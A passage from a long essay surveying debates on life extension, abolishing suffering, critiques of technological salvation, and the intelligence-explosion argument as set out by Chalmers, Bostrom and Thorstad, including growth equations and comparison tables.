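Leon Kass, a physician who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush, made a broader case for mortality in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (*First Things*, 2001). He argued that mortality keeps people interested in life, makes them serious, deepens their love of beauty and of one another, and makes nobility possible. In his view, twenty more years would not give a tennis player 25 percent more pleasure from the game. He considered Homer's gods frivolous because they risk nothing, and pointed to Odysseus, who turned down a goddess's offer of immortality to go home to a wife who would grow old.

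Kass doesn't defend early deaths, and he allows that friendship and the love of learning might flourish even if life had no fixed limit. His deeper argument is that people who long for immortality want something else, such as wisdom, God or complete union with another person, which no amount of extra time will give them. He may well be right about many of them, but that is no reason to die at 80, because someone who would still lack wisdom at 300 presumably lacks it at 80 too.

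Bioethics Today's *Living Forever as Leon Kass* accuses Kass of begging the question, since he doesn't explain why technologies that let people be human for longer should threaten their humanity. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's reversal test (2006) makes this objection more precise by requiring anyone who thinks longer lives would be worse to say whether shorter ones would be better and, if not, why the present length is about right. Kass himself remarks that people once put the natural span at seventy and now put it at ninety. He suggests that evolution may have set the span because it helps each generation make way for the next. Most biologists think ageing arises mainly because natural selection acts only weakly on what happens late in life, which would make our lifespan a poor guide to how long a good life should be.

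The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), partly agrees with Williams's conclusion but bases his argument on scarcity. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* compares his idea with John Rawls's account of justice, in which questions of fair shares arise only when goods are moderately scarce. Scheffler thinks that valuing things similarly depends on time being moderately scarce. A woman who trains as a doctor gives up years she could have spent at the piano, and her willingness to do so is part of what it means for her to care more about medicine. An immortal could do both and would never have to choose. In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler argues that we need to die to stay confident in the value of what we do. *Reconstructing Scheffler's Afterlife* notes that he still considers it reasonable to fear death.

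However, particular experiences can be scarce even when time is not. A daughter is six only once, and a parent who misses that year cannot get it back by living another thousand years.

Scheffler's argument also concerns people who cannot die, whereas the people whose lives Kurzweil hopes to extend still could. IEET, discussing Scheffler, observes that people in this debate often talk past one another because they mean different things by an immortal life. Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin distinguish true immortality, which nothing could end, from medical immortality, in which people no longer die of disease or old age but can still die in accidents. With a one in a thousand risk of death each year, a person has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving five thousand. Such people would still have limited time, though they would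 not know how much. Scheffler could say that things matter less as people have more time, but he would then have to say how much time is too much.

According to Metapsychology's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler also holds that the survival of humanity matters more to each of us, in some respects, than our own survival. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that everyone else will die thirty days after them. Searching for a cure for cancer would then lose most of its point, even though the researchers' own lives would be no shorter. On this view, the extermination that Good mentioned in 1959 would threaten the value of people's lives much more than a failure to abolish ageing would.

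*The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2002), published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2005, argues for the other side through a story in which a dragon stands for ageing. The dragon demands ten thousand people every evening. After centuries of failure, the people stop fighting it, organise the deliveries efficiently and listen to wise men who explain why it is good that the dragon eats them. Engineers eventually kill it with a missile, and the king realises how many people would have lived if the work had begun sooner. In the moral, reprinted by 33rd Square (2013), Bostrom argues that "deathist" stories were a harmless comfort when nobody could do anything about ageing but now discourage people from acting.

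The fable is effective against people who accept death only because they are used to it. Its dragon lives outside the kingdom, and killing it changes nothing about the survivors except that they survive. Williams and Scheffler would reject the comparison with death because they think the length of a life affects what people can care about. Bostrom can make his practical point without refuting them, because he needs only the much more modest claim that most people who die of ageing at 80 would have been glad of another healthy decade or two, and nothing in Williams or Scheffler counts against that.

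### Pain, grief and hunger

The British philosopher David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, wants to abolish suffering as well. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposed using biotechnology to do this for all sentient life, including wild animals. People tend to return to their usual mood after good and bad events, and genes partly determine what that mood is. Pearce would raise it until everyday life varied only between degrees of well-being. A drop in well-being would still signal that something had gone wrong.

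Physical pain warns people of injury, though it is the easiest kind of suffering to imagine fixing. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues traced a complete inability to feel pain in three families from northern Pakistan to mutations in one gene. The boy whose case led to the research had been a street performer who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals. He died before his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off a roof.

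Pearce would keep pain's role as a warning without the suffering. The surgeon Paul Brand tried something similar for leprosy patients who had lost feeling in their hands. His team built gloves with pressure sensors that set off an alarm, but patients ignored it when they wanted to finish a job. When the team tried electric shocks instead, patients switched them off. Brand came to believe that a warning had to hurt and had to be out of the patient's control. This doesn't refute Pearce's proposal, since a sudden drop in mood might be much harder to ignore than a buzzer. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whose rare mutation leaves her with little pain or anxiety, reached her seventies in good spirits, although she sometimes noticed a burn only when she smelled it. Pain that continues for years after an injury has healed no longer works as a warning, and patients who have it want the kind of repair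 that Pearce describes.

Grief, unlike a headache, is about something. If a widower takes a pill and enjoys his wife's funeral, she is still dead, and he may later feel that he betrayed her. George Bonanno and colleagues (2002) followed older people through the death of a husband or wife and found that nearly half showed little depression before or afterwards. In *Love and Death* (2007), the philosopher Dan Moller finds this resilience disturbing, because it seems to show how little difference the dead person made. One could answer that people show their love mostly in what they do while the other person is alive. Still, a drug can treat only grief, or the depression that sometimes follows it, and engineers would have to stop people from dying to remove the loss itself.

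Suffering with social causes is even harder to relieve by technical means. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen estimated that Bengal had about 13 percent more food in 1943, when a famine killed perhaps three million people, than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime inflation had raised the price of rice far beyond the wages of rural labourers. Other researchers dispute his crop figures, but if he is right, a better variety of rice would have done little for those labourers unless they could afford it. Pearce's mood engineering might have made them feel better, but it would not have given them food.

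Critics of Pearce fear a population too contented to complain. He answers that low mood makes people submissive, so happier people would be harder to push around. That is plausible for mild improvements in mood, but less obvious for people who feel superb however their employer treats them.

Technology does solve some social problems. In 1966 the physicist Alvin Weinberg defended what he called the technological fix, arguing that a new device is often easier to introduce than a change in the habits of millions. Airbags, for example, protect even careless drivers. But such a fix works best when it needs little cooperation and nobody powerful profits from the problem. The discoverers of insulin sold their patent for a dollar each in 1923. Almost a century later, about 1.3 million American adults were rationing their insulin because of its cost, according to Adam Gaffney and colleagues (2022).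 Kurzweil expects advanced technology to make the necessities of life nearly free, but manufacturers charged a great deal for insulin even though it was already cheap to make.

### Nozick's machine and Nietzsche's objection

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do these things, not just feel as if they were doing them. Kass (2003) makes a similar objection to happiness from drugs, which he contrasts with the satisfaction people get from what they have done.

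People may refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine partly because they prefer whatever they already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine by mistake and could choose to leave. Nearly half chose to stay when he told them nothing about their real life. So contact with reality matters to many people, but perhaps less than Nozick assumed.

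Pearce replies that he isn't offering Nozick's machine. Someone with a higher baseline mood could have real friends and write a real novel, and cheerful people already tend to be more involved with the world than depressed people. This is a good answer to Nozick, but it leaves a difficulty about what the feelings would mean. Suppose an accountant adds ten thousand pounds to every balance in his books. The books still show which clients are richer, but they no longer show who is in debt. If a child's death lowered a parent's mood from ecstatic to merely very happy, the parent would know it was worse than a good day at work, but might not feel that it was bad.

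Friedrich Nietzsche went further, writing in *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) that the discipline of great suffering had created every enhancement of humanity so far. This is doubtful as a causal claim, because we read the poets who wrote through their illnesses but have no poems from those whom illness stopped from writing. Pearce answers that suffering crushes people more often than it strengthens them, and that a better mood would give them the energy for great projects.

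The philosopher Bernard Reginster, in *The Affirmation of Life* (2006), reads Nietzsche as valuing the overcoming of resistance for its own sake. On this reading, a climber who takes a helicopter to the summit has missed the point of climbing, however pleasant the view. Pearce can accept much of this, because resistance doesn't have to be agony. Chess players, for example, enjoy struggling against a strong opponent. The problem arises when machines can remove the difficulty as well as the pain.

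Bostrom takes up this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a world where technology does every job better than people can. Much of their leisure would lose its purpose too. Nobody would need to go to the gym if a pill produced the same muscles, and parents might find that a robot was better at bringing up their children. He notes that engineers could remove the feeling of boredom, but a life might still be boring even if the person living it never noticed. Elina Makropulos could have taken a pill for her boredom, but that would not have satisfied Williams. Bostrom thinks people in such a world could still have pleasure, rich experience, activities worth doing for their own sake, and games with artificial goals. Their ties to others could also give them purposes. If someone promised their grandmother to tend her grave in person, for example, a robot could not keep that promise for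 them. Bostrom remains hopeful, though the length of his book suggests he doesn't think it obvious what people would do once their problems were solved.

### Salvation by technology

The promise to end death and suffering resembles religious salvation, and some critics think this explains its appeal. The philosopher John Gray, in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), compares it with earlier attempts to defeat death through science. Respectable Victorians and Edwardians collected what they took to be messages from the dead. The Soviet official Leonid Krasin believed that science would one day resurrect great men. After Lenin died in 1924, Krasin tried to preserve the body by freezing it, but it began to decay and embalmers took over. Gray treats Kurzweil as a successor to these people.

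In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, finds the plot of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in the work of Moravec and Kurzweil. Those apocalypses describe a corrupt world, its imminent transformation and a new kingdom where the saved have perfected bodies. In their version, Geraci argues, feeble biology is the corrupt world and computers are the kingdom. He adds that promising such a future brings researchers money and prestige.

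In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned science writer, extends the criticism to technology billionaires. He argues, among other things, that their belief in technological salvation reduces every problem to a problem about technology. This criticism closely fits some of his targets. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen claims that more technology can solve any material problem. The claim is limited to material problems, but it covers hunger and poverty. Kurzweil's list of solvable problems is similar.

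The charge fits Becker's other targets less well. Yudkowsky, for example, has called for an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems, which is a political remedy. Becker could reply that Yudkowsky still expects a properly controlled superintelligence to solve nearly everything afterwards. So "every problem" is too strong for the group as a whole, although the tendency Becker describes is real.

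*The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, takes its acronym from transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. Part of their evidence is that Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. They argue that the movements drive the race to build AI with general abilities, and that this race harms people now in the name of a future utopia. They would rather have engineers build systems for defined purposes, which others can test.

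In reply, Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, accepts in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) that the movements share some members and ideas but objects that treating them as one ideology hides their disagreements. The objection is a good one when it comes to AI, because the label covers both people who want superintelligence as soon as possible and people who want governments to forbid it. The worst parts of eugenics were coercion and the ranking of people by supposed worth. A critic who finds either in a present-day proposal has a strong objection to it, whatever the proposal's intellectual origins.

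### Motive and evidence

Rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists suspected him of bringing Genesis into cosmology. Later evidence favoured a hot, dense beginning. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, one of the cosmists in Gebru and Torres's acronym, had known the philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, who wanted science to resurrect all the dead and expected to need other planets to house them. In 1903 Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation, which engineers still use.

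Supporters of life extension also argue from their opponents' motives. The magazine Cryonics (1991) called philosophers such as Williams "apologists for death", and Bostrom suggests that people praise mortality because they once had no choice about it. If Bostrom's explanation doesn't refute Kass, Geraci's doesn't refute Kurzweil either.

Two papers in the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses* compare belief in these technologies with religious belief. Diane Proudfoot, in *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?*, considers whether people who hope to survive as software are in a better position than those who hope for resurrection. Both need a reason to think that whoever wakes up will be the same person and not a replica, and it is hard to find one in patternism. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, in *Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic*, compare the singularity with the miracles of Christianity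 as a momentous event, distant in time, that nobody living has seen. They find no argument for believing in it, either by proof from accepted premises or by observation, and conclude that believers are relying on faith. They state that they haven't shown that the singularity will not happen.

Believers in the singularity have more observations to point to in 2026, since anyone can test what AI systems do. But an excellent score in mathematics is evidence only about a system's ability in mathematics, and perhaps in research, not about whether an upload would be conscious or hunger would end. Someone who becomes more confident in all of Kurzweil's promises because one of his dates for AI now looks more plausible is treating separate forecasts as a single creed.

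If people predict the singularity because they hope to escape death, their dates should tend to fall just within their own expected lifetimes. Kevin Kelly named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no such pattern. It did find that more than a third of the predictors, writing in different decades, expected human-level AI in 15 to 25 years.

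## The argument in premises: Chalmers, Bostrom and Thorstad

Bringsjord and his colleagues looked for a proof of the singularity from accepted premises and found none. Chalmers had come closest in 2010. He didn't consider his argument conclusive, but he wanted to set out Good's reasoning so clearly that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to identify the step that fails.

### From AI to AI++

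In Chalmers's terms, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. Before long, people will build AI.
2. If they build AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If AI+ arrives, AI++ will follow soon after.
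4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to all four lines. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. The philosopher Jesse Prinz inferred that nobody then alive would see AI++ unless medicine greatly extended their lives. But "within centuries" is an outer limit, so AI++ could arrive much earlier.

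Chalmers qualifies his argument with the phrase "absent defeaters". His paper defines a defeater as something that stops a system from using an ability it has to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on AI research, or a machine's reluctance to build its own replacement. A hostile account of one of his talks, published by IEET, took the phrase more broadly to mean "absent anything that may get in the way", which would make the argument nearly empty. Under the paper's definition, if each improvement turned out to be harder than the last, that would not be a defeater, because the systems would then lack the ability. Someone who expects progress to run out therefore has to reject one of the premises.

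Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with an argument from brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. He measures intelligence by behaviour here, so Searle's objection doesn't arise. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this second argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who asks how hard it is to produce will be living on such a planet, so evolution's success here is weak evidence that the job is easy. Chalmers agreed to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

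The second premise requires an extendible method, Chalmers's term for a way of making AI that engineers can easily improve. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since, as he points out, getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation has the same weakness, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. So the method that best supports the first premise doesn't support the second. Chalmers addresses this by supposing that emulated researchers, running fast and in large numbers, would help to find an extendible method such as machine learning. The most capable AI systems today came from machine learning without any emulation, so this step matters less than it did in 2010.

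### The proportionality thesis

The third premise relies on Good's intelligence explosion. Let AI<sub>0</sub> be the human designers and AI<sub>1</sub> the first machine more intelligent than they are. If AI<sub>1</sub> is a correspondingly better designer, it can build an AI<sub>2</sub> that exceeds it by at least the same margin, AI<sub>2</sub> can build an AI<sub>3</sub>, and so on. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

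If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the gains compound as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent, however many generations follow. Every machine is still better than the one that designed it, as Good said it would be, but the sequence does not produce superintelligence.

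Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He noted that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, and only for as many generations as superintelligence requires. He argued briefly that a 10 percent gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a much larger gain in the next generation. He added that even among humans, a relatively small difference in design ability can have large effects, since Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designs nothing of importance.

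In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) retells a parody suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. Suppose we train a superteacher who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher can train even better teachers, who train better ones still, and a "teaching explosion" follows. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10 percent better than her colleagues doesn't necessarily turn out pupils who teach 10 percent better than theirs, and the pupils' brains limit how good they can become anyway. Machine design may be different, since a designer, unlike a teacher, can give its successor a bigger brain. Good's argument needs facts like this about machines, because its form alone doesn't establish its conclusion.

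### Is intelligence one quantity?

The phrase "ten percent more intelligent" is meaningful only if intelligence is a quantity. Chalmers's paper drew 26 responses in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, of which he counted about seven as wholeheartedly sceptical and four as wholeheartedly in favour. Several of the sceptics questioned what exactly was supposed to be growing. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad lists Prinz and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn among those who doubt that general intelligence is a coherent idea.

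In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2012) objects that Chalmers detaches intelligence from the world. Heylighen argues that intelligence depends on a rich exchange with the surroundings through senses and movement, so it cannot arise in a closed system. He expects superhuman intelligence only in a "Global Brain", a network of people, computers and other technology. Chalmers replied that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, engineers can give an AI a robotic body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain.

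This reply answers the claim that a machine could not be intelligent, but it also implies a slower intelligence explosion. A robot that learns by handling objects is limited by the speed of physical events. If its successor also needs years of practice in the world, a faster processor won't shorten those years much, and the explosion will be slower than it seemed in theory. Training in a simulation would avoid the delay, provided that somebody already knew enough about the real surroundings to simulate them.

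Chalmers also gives a version of his argument that doesn't mention intelligence or require combining different abilities into a single measure of it. This version needs a self-amplifying ability, G, meaning that people can build systems with more of G than they have, and that more of G always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to build systems with G. It also needs a second ability, H, that people care about and that keeps rising as G rises. For example, G might be skill at programming and H skill at some kind of scientific reasoning. If programs that write better programs lead to an explosion in G, H will explode too.

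Proving that intelligence is not one quantity does not refute Chalmers, but it changes the question to which abilities rise together. Chalmers admitted that this was an open question, and that an explosion in programming ability might leave wisdom or the ability to make peace far behind. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes AI as superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, with surprising errors even in the areas where it does well. It defends a view of general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and holds that any reduction of this ability to a single linear quantity would be arbitrary. An intelligence explosion among such systems would be uneven. It might still be dangerous or wonderful, depending on which abilities exploded, but a forecaster could no longer infer from "a thousand times more intelligent" that a machine would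 be good at any particular thing.

### Speed and ceilings

One version of the argument relies only on the fact that computers are getting faster. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that the researchers are programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. Speed would become infinite after four years if physics allowed it.

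The AI researcher Marcus Hutter doubted that this would count as an explosion of intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he imagines a whole society of simulated minds whose bodies, houses and weather all speed up together. The inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside see activity too fast to follow, which eventually looks like noise. Speed has exploded, but neither group has seen anyone become more intelligent. If only the minds speed up, they have longer to think between observations. Their decisions should improve, though perhaps only up to a point, because they have no more information than before.

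Chalmers thinks speed alone would be impressive. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of brilliant people did in five years on the Manhattan Project. He suggests that it would be as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, even if it thought no better than those people did.

Intelligence might also have a maximum. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the perfect strategy plays as well as any possible being. Hutter and Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their formal measure gives every agent a score between zero and one. No agent can score higher than an ideal one called AIXI, which no real computer could run. At face value this rules out an explosion, but Hutter shows that the result depends on the scale. If a chess program's score, I, rises steadily towards 1, then 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity.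 He considers the original scale more natural for chess, but he doesn't claim to know whether intelligence in the real world has such a maximum, or how far below it people are.

Chalmers had noticed the same difficulty. He wrote that for almost any scale on which intelligence explodes, there is another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it does not. He asked for a scale that agrees well enough with ordinary judgements. But the proportionality thesis is about ratios of intelligence, and ordinary judgements are little help with those. We can judge that a person is cleverer than a mouse, but it is much harder to judge whether the gap is a factor of ten or a million.

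The computer scientist Drew McDermott came close to discussing the proportionality thesis when he objected that a series of ever smaller gains may approach a limit. Chalmers answered that, by his definitions, each new machine must beat its designer by at least a fixed margin. That is correct, but it only means McDermott should have denied that the next machine in the series will exist. Chalmers called it a "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might largely depend on it.

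### Chollet and Walsh

The AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, alongside a body, an education and a civilisation. Most people with exceptionally high IQs lead ordinary lives, which suggests to him that their surroundings hold them back. No human being has ever designed something more intelligent than themselves, and if civilisation as a whole one day does so, it will have taken thousands of years. He added that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and more scientists. Yet he judged that its progress had been roughly linear, despite exponential growth in the number of researchers.

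Yudkowsky replied that a chimpanzee brought up in a human home doesn't learn physics, so brains make an enormous difference when the surroundings are the same. Chollet's observation about lone geniuses also applies poorly to software, because an AI system that can do a researcher's job can run as a hundred thousand copies, which is more like a large institution than a genius. Chollet's point about science is better, because science is a real process of self-improvement that has not exploded. But whether its progress is "linear" depends on how one counts discoveries, and the earlier disputes over lists of milestones showed how hard that is.

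In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh accepted that machines may surpass people but gave six reasons to doubt that they would then run away. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied to each of them, after having published a similar list himself:

| Walsh's reason | Yampolskiy's reply |
|---|---|
| A dog that thinks faster is still a dog | Nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training |
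| Human intelligence is nothing special, so reaching it need not set anything off | In theory a person with unlimited time and paper can compute whatever any computer can, which may make the human level special |
| Being good at a task differs from being good at improving yourself at it | A machine better than humans at everything is better at AI research, if improvement is possible |
| Returns diminish | Diminishing gains can still add up to infinity |
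| The universe has physical limits | They may be too far away to matter |
| Some problems are beyond any computer | A superintelligence doesn't have to solve them |

Yampolskiy considers the third objection the strongest, because we can only speculate about whether improvement will remain possible. The objection is more or less a denial of the proportionality thesis. His reply about diminishing returns is correct but doesn't help him much. His example, the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., does grow without limit, but the total passes 10 only after 12,367 terms, and reaching 100 takes more than 10<sup>43</sup>. A machine whose gains followed this series would improve forever, but there would be no explosion unless each improvement also came much faster than the last.

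### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom put the question in a form that allows calculation. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he wrote:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The equation is true almost by definition, much like the formula that speed is distance divided by time. Using it to make a forecast requires assumptions about how the two quantities change as the system improves.

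Thorstad reports what happens on Bostrom's assumptions. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold shortly before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. The following version of the equation yields these figures:

dI/dt = a(1 + I)/R

I is the system's intelligence and starts at 1, R is recalcitrance, and t is time in months. Human researchers contribute a constant 1 to the effort, and the system contributes an amount equal to its intelligence, I. The constant a is ln 2/18, or about 0.0385 per month. It makes intelligence double every 18 months when the researchers work alone and recalcitrance is 1/I, which is Bostrom's assumption.

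With R = 1/I the equation becomes dI/dt = aI(1 + I), and the solution is

t = (1/a) ln(2I/(1 + I))

As I grows, 2I/(1 + I) approaches 2, so t approaches ln 2/a, which is 18 months. This is the hyperbolic growth described earlier. The other two columns keep the same effort and change only the assumption about recalcitrance.

| Time for intelligence to grow | R = 1/I (gets easier) | R = 1 (stays the same) | R = I (gets harder) |
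|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 15 months |
| Tenfold | 15.5 months | 3.7 years | 16 years |
| A thousandfold | 18 months | 13 years | 2,150 years |

The result depends on the assumption about R. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, and if it rises in step with intelligence, growth settles to one unit every 26 months. Observers would also have trouble telling in time which case they were in, because when intelligence has doubled, the three forecasts differ by less than eight months, which is well within the error of any existing measure of machine intelligence.

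Bostrom chose R = 1/I based on the history of computing. If computer capacity has doubled every 18 months while the effort devoted to it stayed about the same, each unit must have become easier to add in proportion to the number already there. He also gave more specific reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, the first working brain emulation would leave many easy improvements. An AI could absorb the whole Library of Congress or run on more hardware, and one clever software insight might even be enough on its own.

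### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad's paper is the fullest attack on these growth assumptions. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he denies that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to exceed human intelligence by orders of magnitude. His case doesn't depend on the earlier objections to reductionism, so a materialist who thinks that minds are programs and intelligence is a single number could accept it.

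Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. Sustained growth of this kind is rare, so he gives it a low probability in advance and asks for strong evidence, not just an argument that it is possible.

His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Economists have found a similar decline in the productivity of the research behind Moore's law. The drug figures partly reflect stricter testing, but the pattern is common. Thorstad doesn't think that handing the work to machines would end it, because the easy ideas would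 still be gone.

The third reason is bottlenecks. Suppose that a research project takes a hundred days, and that AI reduces ninety days of the work to nothing. The remaining ten days still have to pass, so the project can go at most ten times as fast, however good AI is at the rest. Building a chip factory or generating electricity could easily be the slow tenth. This arithmetic is sound, but the limit depends on how much of the work AI can do. If AI could also eliminate nine of the last ten days, the project would go a hundred times as fast. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of research into a year.

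The fourth reason is physical limits. Chips overheat, factories cost billions, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. It is hard to say how near these limits are. Hutter agrees that physics probably rules out infinite growth, but he thinks today's computers are so far from the limits that reaching them would still transform the world. Limits that distant would rule out a singularity only in the mathematical sense, in which growth becomes infinite.

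Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers in 2022 would have been 33 million times as intelligent as those in 1972, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible.

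It is implausible, but whether growth counts as linear again depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above her opponent should score ten points for every one of his, and a player rated 800 above should score a hundred. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving exponentially when measured by odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply measures of performance that rise exponentially, and in chess they can do so by converting his ratings into odds. His fifth reason and the proportionality thesis both depend on whether odds or rating points are closer to what people mean by intelligence, which is hard to say.

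### Turing and Moore's law

Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers's Turing example is more damaging. The example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that large returns will last through many rounds of self-improvement. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Chalmers could talk about design ability throughout, as his argument about G allows, but the example would still fail because Turing's machines could not design anything. It is also not obvious that the difference between Turing and an average person was small.

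Bostrom's specific reasons are a little stronger. Thorstad accepts that engineers would soon improve the first emulation and that more data helps, but he sees no reason to expect the gains to continue until they produce superintelligence. He notes that humanity already has the knowledge in the Library of Congress, and that it has brought only limited gains. Companies have since trained language models on enormous collections of text, with large gains but no sudden leap to superintelligence, roughly as he would have predicted. He regards Bostrom's appeal to a single clever insight as a restatement of the hope it is supposed to support.

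Thorstad then challenges Bostrom's account of the history, arguing that Moore's law took increasing research effort to sustain. According to the economists he cites, doubling the number of transistors took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that hardware's recalcitrance was rising, so Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

The first half of this correction changes Bostrom's result less than Thorstad suggests. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit, not for one more doubling. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the period, so a doubling in 2014 added roughly three million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971. If it took only eighteen times the effort, the effort per transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. If we treat transistors as a measure of intelligence, as Bostrom seems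 to when he appeals to Moore's law, recalcitrance fell almost as fast as he assumed. With the corrected figure, his equation reaches infinity after about 23 months instead of 18.

So Thorstad's case against the equation depends on his other point, that transistors don't measure intelligence. If every thousandfold increase in transistors adds only a fixed number of units of intelligence, each unit takes more effort than the last, and there is no intelligence explosion. He is probably right that intelligence has not risen 33-millionfold on any useful scale. But this is again a claim about how to measure intelligence, and the slower growth of research productivity doesn't establish it.

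### Who has to prove what?

Critics of Thorstad's paper object that growth can be hyperbolic even when ideas get harder to find. Diminishing returns concern the progress obtained from a fixed amount of effort, and in an intelligence explosion the effort is not fixed. A system twice as intelligent might supply four times the effort, because it is a better researcher and also earns the money to run more copies of itself. Effort would then grow as I<sup>2</sup>, where I is intelligence. Even if recalcitrance rose with the square root of I, intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to I<sup>1.5</sup> and still become infinite in a finite time. Some economic models of AI have this structure.

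Thorstad has answered that he never called diminishing returns decisive, since anybody can overcome them on paper by assuming stronger growth elsewhere. He offers them as one of five reasons for initial scepticism, and reasonably asks for a good argument on the other side. The example in the last paragraph shows that an explosion is possible, but a proponent would still have to show that effort will grow as the square of intelligence, and keep doing so even as chip factories, power stations and money lag behind.

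In the same reply, Thorstad limits his argument by allowing that diminishing returns may be no great threat to research that takes AI "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond the present. His objections are strongest against Bostrom's 18 months and much weaker against Chalmers, whose "soon after" means decades. With constant recalcitrance, the middle column of the table shows a thousandfold gain in 13 years without hyperbolic growth. Thorstad would ask for evidence that recalcitrance will stay constant, but there is little evidence either for that or for the view that it will rise in step with intelligence.

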